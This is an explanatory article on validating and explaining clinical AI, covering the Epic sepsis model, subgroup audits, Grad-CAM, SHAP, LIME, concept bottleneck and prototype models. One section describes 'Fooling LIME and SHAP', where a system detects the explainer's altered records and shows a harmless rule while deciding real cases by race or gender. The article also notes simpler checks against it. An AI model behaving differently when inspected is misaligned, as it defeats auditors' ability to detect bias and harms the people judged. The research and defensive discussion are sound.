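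Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. Raising the threshold would also miss more cases, and it would leave the AUC at 0.63, because the AUC covers every threshold. Epic has a better defence in how it defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but had defined sepsis by billing codes. The Michigan team thought that definition imprecise and of little clinical use. So the developer and the outside researchers could both report their results honestly and still disagree about whether the model worked.

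The model's performance also varied from place to place. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a later study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Across the outside tests that Tuttle and colleagues cite, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

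Version 2 did better than version 1. Wong and colleagues found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 across 227,091 encounters at their four health systems, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. But only 13% to 26% of the patients version 2 flagged had sepsis at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

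This history partly supports London. Researchers discovered version 1 was failing by counting its mistakes, without needing an explanation of a single alert. To work out why, however, they needed to know that antibiotic orders were among its inputs. Once researchers suspect a cause like that, they can build it into the next test. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did so in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, which tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. When they kept only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Doing the same for blood cultures or antibiotics didn't produce a similar drop.

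### Right 90% of the time, but for whom?

Suppose a system predicts whether patients will deteriorate and is right for 900 out of 1,000. Of the 1,000 patients, 100 take beta-blockers, which can hide a fast pulse, and the system is right for only 60 of them. A doctor who knows only the overall figure will expect a 10% chance of error for a patient on beta-blockers, when the real chance is 40%.

A subgroup audit would find this without any explanation, by counting results separately for people on beta-blockers. The doctor would then know to be more careful with all 100 of them. A faithful explanation could add something if it separated the patients whose normal pulse decided the output from those whose pulse made no difference. The last two rows of the table show how that might look.

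| Patients | Number | System right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Not on beta-blockers | 900 | 840 | 93% |
| On beta-blockers | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| On beta-blockers, pulse decided the output | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| On beta-blockers, pulse made no difference | 50 | 45 | 90% |

With this information, the doctor could rely on the system for half of the group and largely disregard it for the other half, but only if the explanation is faithful. If the system cited the pulse at random, it would be right about 60% of the time whether it cited the pulse or not, and the doctor would learn nothing that the audit had not already shown. If it always cited the pulse, the doctor could not tell the two halves apart. Anyone with the patients' outcomes can check for both problems, so the explanation needs validation just as the prediction does.

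An audit also depends on choosing the right groups. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for version 2 was 0.88 for men and 0.90 for women, and between 0.88 and 0.92 for each racial group, so an audit by sex and race would have raised little concern. But the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of sepsis cases. More than two-thirds of the encounters involved people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. The overall AUC is probably high in large part because those people are easy to tell from the seriously ill.

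Accuracy is even harder to measure in small groups. If the system is right for 60 out of 100 patients, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. If it is right for 12 out of 20, the range is roughly 40% to 80%. No hospital has enough patients to audit every combination of age, illness and medication. In these cases, a faithful explanation may be most useful to the auditors, because it can suggest which groups to check.

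Differences between hospitals raise a similar problem. Some critics Blackman and Veerapen quote say a drug trial's results carry over to other hospitals more readily than a model's, since a change in the data can make a model less accurate even at another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen answer that explanations don't guarantee a model will work elsewhere either, because a reasonable-sounding explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Local testing is the more direct remedy, though it has to be repeated when the model or the patients change.

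### What validation would have to show

Accurate advice may still not help patients. In Copenhagen, for example, dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether version 2 of the sepsis model saved lives. London, like Babic and colleagues, would agree that accuracy is not enough, since they want trials that test what happens to patients or how a device performs in its users' hands. Such trials are scarce. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI devices by a route that usually requires no clinical trial, only evidence that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

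Cinà and colleagues call the choice between evaluation and explanation a false dichotomy. Trials are slow and expensive, they often enrol unrepresentative patients, and their results can go out of date. Explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. It is unclear how often this happens. In the 2022 preprint of their article, Cinà and colleagues wrote that explanation methods already eliminate the vast majority of models before testing, but in the published version they wrote only that models may be discarded this way.

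Some decisions call for reasons however accurate the system is. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that has too few dialysis machines and allocates them using a model that predicts the extent of each patient's kidney damage. They think the hospital should use an interpretable model from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate, so that everyone knows the rule in advance. A post-hoc explanation would not be enough, because a patient who is refused a machine needs to know the rule the hospital actually applied.

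## Do heat maps and feature scores show how a predictive model decided?

Babic and colleagues warned that the reasons in a post-hoc explanation may differ from the ones behind the model's output. Researchers can test heat maps and feature scores for this problem, and most of the well-known tests date from 2018 to 2022. Some explanation methods turned out to depend very little on the model, and the better ones still leave out information a doctor would want.

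### How Grad-CAM draws a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the most common heat-map method in medical imaging. It works on convolutional networks, a type of image classifier that passes a picture through many layers of pattern detectors. The last layer produces a stack of coarse grids, which are 7 by 7 in the chest X-ray model that Kayser and colleagues built. A high number in a cell means one of the network's patterns is strongly present in that part of the image.

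To explain a score for pneumonia, the software does the following:

1. It runs the X-ray through the network and records the score, y.
2. For every cell in every grid, it calculates how much y would change if the number in that cell rose very slightly. This rate of change is the gradient.
3. It averages the gradients across each grid, which gives one weight per grid.
4. It multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the grids together, cell by cell.
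5. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it in.

As formulas, steps 2 to 5 are:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

heat map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

Aₖ(i,j) is the number in row i and column j of grid k, Z is the number of cells in a grid, and αₖ is the grid's weight. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose there are only two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. In the cell at the base of the right lung, the grids contain 4 and 5, so the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the cell lights up. In a cell near the top of the lung, they contain 1 and 5, so the total is −0.5, and the cell stays blank. That blank cell held evidence against pneumonia, but it looks the same as a cell that made no difference, so a doctor can't use the map to find out what counted against the diagnosis.

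The map is also less precise than it looks. The networks Selvaraju and colleagues used had final grids of 14 by 14 cells. In a coarser 7-by-7 grid, each cell covers a seventh of the film's width. Stretching the grid gives it smooth edges that can seem to follow the outline of a lesion. The gradient also measures the effect of a very small change, so it may not match the effect of covering the whole region and running the model again.

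### How Shapley values divide a risk score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method for explaining risk scores. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the items in the patient's record, and the payoff is the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average prediction.

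A hypothetical model predicts sepsis from a patient's blood pressure and blood lactate, which often rises in severe illness. The predicted risk is 10% with neither measurement, 30% with only lactate, 20% with only blood pressure, and 60% with both. How much a measurement adds to the risk depends on whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two amounts.

| Order | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
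|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 points (10% to 30%) | 30 points (30% to 60%) |
| Blood pressure first | 40 points (20% to 60%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| Average | 30 points | 20 points |

For any number of items, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the score for item i, and n is the number of items. S stands for each possible set of the other items, including the empty set, |S| is how many items it has, and v(S) is the prediction when only those items are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the items in S come before i. With two items it is always one half, so lactate gets ½ × 20 + ½ × 40 = 30.

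The two scores add up to 50 percentage points, the whole rise from 10% to 60%. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind that always add up correctly, give a missing item a score of zero, and never lower an item's score when the model changes so that the item contributes more. This proof doesn't mean the scores answer every question a doctor might have.

For instance, the scores don't show how the two items work together. Lactate alone adds 20 points and blood pressure alone adds 10. The remaining 20 points appear only when both are known, and the method splits them equally, which gives scores of 30 and 20. A second model, in which the items don't interact, might predict 40% from lactate alone and 30% from blood pressure alone, and this patient's scores would be the same. If the doctor discovers that the blood pressure cuff was faulty and removes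 the reading, the first model's prediction falls to 30% and the second's to 40%, a difference the doctor couldn't have predicted from the scores.

The number of feature combinations also doubles with each added feature. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model has 66 features, which gives about 74 billion billion combinations. Software therefore has to use shortcuts that depend on the type of model, or estimate the scores from a sample.

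### A high score is not a cause

A score of 30 points for lactate, like an ablation result, describes the model's behaviour. It does not measure how lowering lactate would affect the patient.

The difference matters more when an item records what staff have done. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) used a model trained on 284,302 hospital admissions to predict death or transfer to intensive care, and explained its predictions with Integrated Gradients, another feature-attribution method. In one example, the oxygen concentration a patient was receiving 25.8 hours after admission had a score 4.5 standard deviations above the average for all the items. Staff give more oxygen to patients who are struggling to breathe, so a high concentration is a sensible warning sign. Turning the oxygen down would probably lower the predicted risk,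 but it could kill the patient.

That example shows two more difficulties in reading such scores. A figure of 4.5 standard deviations can't be converted into percentage points of risk without more information. Every score is also relative to a reference patient, here the median of 100 randomly chosen admissions. The same oxygen level might look unremarkable among patients already in intensive care.

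### Correlated inputs distort the scores

To calculate a prediction "with only the blood pressure known", the software fills in the missing lactate with values from other patients and averages the results, because most models can't accept a blank. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using patients who match on the known items, but to simplify the calculation they allow the software to treat the inputs as independent and draw the missing values from any patient. The two approaches can give very different scores when inputs are correlated.

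Suppose a record contains two lactate results from the same blood sample, one from the laboratory and one from a bedside machine, and they nearly always agree. The model uses only the laboratory result. Its prediction is 10% on average and 50% for a patient with high lactate.

If the software treats the inputs as independent, the laboratory result gets all 40 points and the bedside result gets none. If it uses matching patients, the bedside result is as informative as the laboratory result, so whichever comes first raises the prediction to 50%. Each result then gets 20 points, even though the model never uses the bedside result.

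Treating the inputs as independent gives the more faithful answer here, but it means running the model on patients who can't exist, such as one whose lactate is 6 in the laboratory and 1 at the bedside. A model that used both results could give any output for such a patient, because it had no similar cases to learn from. The scores would then partly reflect its outputs for impossible patients.

Correlation can also push an important problem down the list when related measurements split the credit. If four related blood tests together add 40 points, each may get only 10. Age, with 15, would come first, although the illness behind the four tests mattered far more to the prediction. This is a particular risk for tools that show only the top three factors, like the prototype that intensive-care staff saw in Rahman and colleagues' study.

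### LIME and the shortcuts it can reveal

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is simpler. It makes many copies of one case with parts switched off, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the model on every copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the black box f on the nearby copies, π measures closeness, and Ω penalises complexity. Lundberg and Lee found that, for a particular choice of L, π and Ω, this calculation produces Shapley values.

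A weighted sum may fit the model badly even close to the original case. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the software can measure the fit and show the result to the user. This would be a useful warning for a doctor, because the bar chart alone doesn't show whether the fit is good or bad.

LIME's early successes were in finding shortcuts, patterns that go with the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. The explanations showed that it was relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". As with the asthma pattern, the accuracy figure had not revealed this. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

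Medical data can contain shortcuts like this too. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which a patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis, which any list of important features would have exposed. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021), cited in Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), reports that classifiers for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays also relied on shortcuts.

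A COVID-19 classifier could learn a shortcut. Suppose all the films of infected patients came from one hospital, which marks the patient's right side with a large "R" in the corner, and all the other films came from hospitals that use a smaller letter. A network could classify nearly every film correctly from the letter alone. A heat map that highlighted the corner would make the shortcut obvious, because no lung disease is there.

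### A map shows where, but not what

The heat map is much less helpful if the shortcut lies over the lungs. Suppose the first hospital's machine also produces slightly paler films. A bright area over the base of the lung could mean that the network responded to pneumonia there, to the paleness, or to a wire that crosses the same spot. A property of the whole picture has no specific location to highlight. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which highlighting patches of the image could not explain.

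Doctors notice this limitation. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave heat maps the lowest average satisfaction score of the techniques they saw. One surgeon complained that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident".

So a heat map is better for raising suspicions about what the model relied on than for confirming them. If the map highlights the letter in the corner, someone can cover the letter, run the model again and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it highlights the base of the lung, they can adjust the brightness of the film and run the model again. These tests, which are ablations or similar to them, are practical for a developer or an auditor with many films, but a doctor with one patient rarely has the time or the access.

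### Do the maps depend on the model at all?

A heat map can describe a model only if the map changes when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and redrew the map at each stage. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so its map should have looked completely different. Second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its maps should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

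Grad-CAM and a plain map of the gradients passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce sharper, more attractive pictures, failed. Their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without a trained model. Some of the maps looked very similar to that output. Tracing the outlines in a photograph of a single bird will highlight the bird.

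Other methods fell in between. Maps from Integrated Gradients still showed the shape of the bird after the researchers scrambled several blocks of the network. But the map's signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, soon bore no relation to the original signs. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the scrambled network's map for a real explanation.

The checks are only a minimum requirement, because a method that drew a different random pattern for every set of weights would pass them without explaining anything. Researchers still use the first check on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

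Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, repeated the weight-scrambling check on chest X-rays. They tested eight methods on two public collections, 10,675 films for collapsed lung and 14,863 for pneumonia. Five methods failed on the collapsed-lung films and two on the pneumonia films. Grad-CAM passed on both. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM also passed on both, which contradicts the earlier result. Passing depends on the threshold researchers choose, and that may explain the difference. Arun and colleagues passed a method if the scrambled network's map resembled the original less than two different patients' maps resembled each other. Chest X-rays look fairly alike, so two patients' maps may be similar too, which would make the test easier to pass.

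### Do the maps point to the disease?

Arun and colleagues also measured how well each map matched the region marked as abnormal in the dataset, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1. They compared the maps with networks trained to find the abnormal region and with a very crude alternative, the average of all the marked regions in the training and validation films, which is the same for every patient.

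| What produced the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the eight methods (Smooth Integrated Gradients) | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Best of the eight methods (XRAI) | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Same average picture for every patient | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Network trained to find the area | 0.40 | 0.60 |

On the pneumonia films, the average picture beat every method except XRAI, so anyone who knew roughly where pneumonia tends to appear could have done better than most of the heat maps without looking at the patient's film. XRAI located the disease best, but it failed the weight-scrambling check on both collections because its maps changed too little when the network lost what it had learned.

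*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists at locating ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings independently. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but according to the preprint, its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the separate group's. Its brightest point landed inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the single point those radiologists chose.

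The results varied a lot by finding. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions, which are often small, but 56.1% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Grad-CAM tended to do worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes, or appeared in several places on one film. Three-dimensional scans may be harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps and judged that 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion and that none pointed accurately to its core.

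These tests measure whether a heat map agrees with a radiologist. The model may rely on something the radiologist didn't mark, so a low score doesn't show that the map is unfaithful. For example, many patients with a collapsed lung have a tube in their chest to drain the air, and Arun and colleagues note that a network could use the tube as a clue. A faithful map would then highlight the tube and score badly, because much of the tube lies outside the marked area. A map that always highlighted the edge of the lung would score well, but it would mislead the doctor about what the model had used.

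Saporta and colleagues report a possible example. Their model detected "support devices" such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUC of 0.97, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device in only 36% of films. The map may have been wrong, or the model may have been using some other sign that the patient was seriously ill. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the model or the mapping method is at fault.

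Arun and colleagues also trained two networks of the same design separately on the same films and compared their maps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity on the collapsed-lung films ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the method. Two networks trained to outline the collapsed lung scored 0.98. The two classifiers might have learned to use different parts of the film, in which case their maps should differ. But a hospital that installs an update should not assume that the new version's maps mean what the old ones did.

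### How to hide a biased rule from LIME and SHAP

A dishonest developer can exploit the impossible patients that LIME and SHAP create. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). For each of three datasets, covering 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants, they wrote a rule that decided purely by race or gender.

They then trained a second program to tell real records from the altered copies that LIME and SHAP generate. The copies were easy to spot because they often combine values that don't occur together in real people. The combined system applied the biased rule to real records but switched to a harmless rule, which ignored race and gender, when it detected an altered copy. Slack and colleagues report that neither LIME nor SHAP flagged race or gender as important for any of the test cases, although nothing else had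 influenced the decisions on real people.

None of the data was medical, but a company could do the same with a model that gave uninsured patients a lower priority. A hospital that tested the model with SHAP might see only age and blood pressure in the scores. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of attack. A simpler check would be to change only the insurance entry in real records and see whether the output changes. The edited records would still look like those of real patients, so it would probably be harder for the system to detect the test.

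The experiment also matters for most developers, who don't want to deceive anyone. LIME and SHAP rely heavily on how the model behaves on altered records. A model can accidentally behave differently on those records than on real ones, especially if its inputs are strongly correlated, and then the explanation will be wrong.

### When the methods disagree

If two methods explain the same prediction differently, a user has to choose between them or ignore both. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance who used these methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed.

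The interviewees cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues devised measures of agreement based on these criteria. Feature agreement, for example, is the number of features that appear in both methods' top k, divided by k. If two lists of five share three features, their agreement is 0.6. A stricter version counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. The researchers applied the measures to six explanation methods, eight models and four real datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data.

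They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The clinicians in Rahman and colleagues' study chose in a similar way, preferring the list that fitted their own view of the patient.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they may be answering different questions. In the example with two lactate results, scores of 40 and 0 are correct for one question, and scores of 20 and 20 are correct for another. But a hospital screen shows "main factors" in both cases, so the doctor doesn't know which question the software has answered.

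Agreement between explanations doesn't prove they are faithful either. Slack and colleagues' system made both LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations, so a user who compared the two would have felt reassured. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how developers can deliberately train models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. This might give users a more consistent picture, but the explanations still need testing against the model.

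### What the medical studies measure

Heat maps remain the standard choice in medical imaging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations. Thirty-seven used heat maps or other attribution methods. Grad-CAM appeared in 20, SHAP in nine and LIME in six. Guided Backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' checks in 2018, appeared in two.

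The evidence is mostly weak. About two-thirds of the studies involved ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies at low risk of bias. The reviewers sorted the outcomes into six groups, including whether clinicians understood the explanation, whether they trusted it and whether it improved their decisions, but none of the groups covers whether the explanation matched what the model had done.

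Clinicians' ratings are a poor test of whether a heat map shows how a model decided. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated Guided Backpropagation highly, probably in part because of its sharp outlines. Ten radiologists who saw several attribution methods applied to prostate MRI scans rated them all poorly, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. But the radiologists could judge only whether the maps made medical sense, and a map can highlight the wrong place because the model used that place in its decision.

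Researchers can test an explanation method by building a model that follows a known rule and checking whether the method finds it. Slack and colleagues did this with race and gender, and a developer could do it with a chest X-ray classifier by adding a small mark to every film labelled pneumonia. If the trained network depends on the mark but the heat map highlights the lung, the map is wrong, even if a radiologist finds it convincing. Ud Din and colleagues say that explanations have no objective ground truth to check them against, and that is largely true of a finished clinical model, because nobody knows in advance what drives its output.

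## Can a model be built so that its explanation is its calculation?

Doctors need heat maps and feature scores only when they can't read the model itself. Rudin argues that, for decisions with serious consequences, developers should build inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. For example, anyone can add up a short points score, so its calculation is also its explanation. The proposal depends on whether doctors can read such models and how much accuracy they lose by using them.

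### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched the black box exactly would make the black box unnecessary, while any other explanation will be wrong for some patients, and the doctor won't know which ones. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for about one patient in ten.

An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while using different inputs. US courts use COMPAS, a program whose workings are secret, to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and, because that model depended on race, accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so race could have stood in for them in ProPublica's model.

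The dilemma is convincing for an explanation of a whole model, but less convincing for a claim about one patient. "Without the antibiotic order, the model would have recommended treatment for heart failure" is either true or false, and ablation can settle which without reproducing the rest of the model. A short explanation of a complicated function can therefore be true even though it can't be complete.

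Rudin's argument also requires readable models to be accurate enough, and she calls it a myth that a more interpretable model must be less accurate. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin expects such results because a finite dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If that set of models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. Rudin only suspects that this is common, so developers have to check whether it holds for each task.

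### Additive models

An additive model adds up a separate curve for each item in the record, as Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model did:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

Here x₁ might be the patient's age, and g₁ is the curve that converts age into a contribution to the score. A reader can plot each curve to see how the model uses that input. In the simplest version, a points score, each curve is a step function.

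Take an invented score for deterioration with three terms, and a 30-year-old patient:

| Item | This patient | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate above 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure below 90 | 85 | 1 |
| Age under 40 | 30 | −1 |
| Total | | 2 |

A formula then turns the total into a risk. Rudin presents a score for reoffending whose conversion table follows risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(total − 1)). Applied here, that formula converts a total of 2 into a risk of 73%. If the blood pressure cuff was faulty and the true pressure is normal, the total falls to 1 and the risk to 50%. The doctor can work this out on paper, which wasn't possible with the Shapley values in the earlier lactate example. How much risk a point adds depends on the total. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 3 to 4 adds only 7.

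Good scores of this kind are hard to find by hand. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months adding, dropping and rounding items. Software can now search for the best whole-number points, with a penalty for each extra item. But the search is computationally difficult, and someone with medical knowledge still has to choose sensible items.

Correlated inputs can make the points misleading. Suppose the score includes both the laboratory and the bedside lactate from the earlier example, and they agree for every patient in the training data. The software could give a high laboratory result 2 points and a high bedside result none. It could also give them 1 point each, or 5 and −3. All three versions add 2 points when both results are high, so they fit the data equally well. A doctor who saw the −3 might conclude that a high lactate protects patients. The explanation is faithful, because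 the model does subtract 3 points, but it doesn't show how lactate affects patients.

The choice of version also affects patients. If the bedside machine fails and shows a normal result, the three versions add 2, 1 and 5 points for the same high laboratory lactate. For a patient with no other points, the predicted risks would be 73%, 50% and 98%. Developers can reduce the problem by removing near-duplicates, but medical records contain many items that overlap less obviously.

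Separate curves also can't show how two items work together. Developers therefore add terms for pairs of items, which a reader can view as contour maps. A model that uses 66 items, like version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, has 2,145 possible pairs. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the usual methods produce contours too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against what is known. Koike restricted each map to a simple hill shape. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as additive models without pairs, and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs.

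### Concept bottleneck models

An X-ray has no named items to add up, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the model name what it sees before it reaches a conclusion. They tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, each of which radiologists had graded for arthritis and for ten findings. It works as follows:

1. A neural network, g, reads the film and gives a value to each finding, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space.
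2. A smaller network, f, calculates the severity of the arthritis from those ten values alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)).
3. If a radiologist thinks the "bone spur" is only a mark on the film, they can change that value and run f again.

A radiologist can check the film for a bone spur that g reports, even though nobody can follow how g found it. In simulations, correcting some of g's findings made the severity grades substantially more accurate.

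The design works only if each value measures the finding it is named after. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) with knee models that had only one intermediate finding. Such a model should not predict severity better than the radiologists' own value for that finding. The table shows the average size of the errors (root mean square), so lower is better.

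| What the severity grade was based on | One finding at a time | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' own values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Model with its two networks trained separately | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Model with its two networks trained together | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

When the researchers trained the two networks together, any single finding predicted the grade nearly as accurately as all ten. The value labelled "bone spurs" must therefore have carried other information about the knee, which is called concept leakage. Training the networks together encourages leakage because it adjusts g to pass on anything that makes the final grade more accurate.

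Leakage can happen even when g is trained without any information about the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using data with every 4 and 5 removed, so the correct answer was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. If the scores had carried no useful information, it would have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores were degrees of confidence that depended on a digit's shape, so they gave clues to which digit it was. For example, a 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does.

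*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal test for this kind of leakage. There is leakage if the model's value for a finding reveals more about the diagnosis than the true finding does. In notation, this is I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where C is the true finding, Ĉ is the model's value for it, Y is the diagnosis, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

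One remedy for leakage is to allow only yes or no for each finding. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that such models can't leak, by definition, if the findings are also learned separately from the diagnosis. Mahinpei and colleagues disagree, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about their images than one might expect. Whatever the questions are, the combination of answers can encode other information. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs of birds and everyday objects, and found that yes-or-no concepts leaked less than graded ones but often made the final predictions worse. It also found that models could name concepts accurately while relying on the wrong part of the picture.

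For a doctor, leakage defeats the purpose of the design. Suppose a chest X-ray model outputs "patch at the right lung base: 0.8", and part of that number reflects the type of X-ray machine. The radiologist sees the patch and agrees, without knowing that the machine has influenced the diagnosis. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) describes one response, a system that takes its findings from radiologists' reports, using phrases that radiologists have chosen. This gives the findings' names a better medical basis, but someone still has to test whether their values reflect anything else.

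### Prototype models

A prototype model explains its answer by showing similar cases. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced a well-known version for photographs of birds. During training, the network selects parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of one species or the wing stripe of another. Given a new picture, it measures how closely each part resembles each prototype. It then multiplies the similarities by fixed weights, adds them up for each species and picks the species with the highest total. The user sees the matching parts side by side, and the network calculated its answer from those matches.

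Barnett and colleagues adapted the idea to breast X-rays in 2021, and Grote discusses their model in *The Allure of Simplicity*. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps on some of the training images, because their shape helps show whether a lump is cancerous. The model then compared the edges of new lumps with its stored examples.

The weakness of this explanation is that the network can treat two patches as similar when they don't look alike, because it compares lists of numbers computed from the images. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that specially designed noise, or the ordinary traces of JPEG compression, could make the bird network produce incoherent matches. Hospitals also compress and convert images. A radiologist who sees two lumps side by side will naturally compare their edges, but the network may have matched them on something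 the radiologist can't see.

The stored examples can also be poor. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) compared three prototype models on breast X-rays and found that some prototypes were irrelevant, some mixed different abnormalities, and some duplicated others. In other designs, a prototype is an average of many cases and exists only as numbers. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, notes that people may not be able to tell what such a prototype means.

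### What does a readable model cost in accuracy?

Interpretable models such as generalised additive models seem to lose little accuracy on data in tables, like health records. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared the two on 430 datasets. Neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more predictors, though this advantage shrank over time.

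This only modestly supports Rudin in medicine. Only 12 of the papers were about health. The typical dataset had 1,400 cases and seven predictors, far fewer predictors than a hospital record contains, and most of the networks were small.

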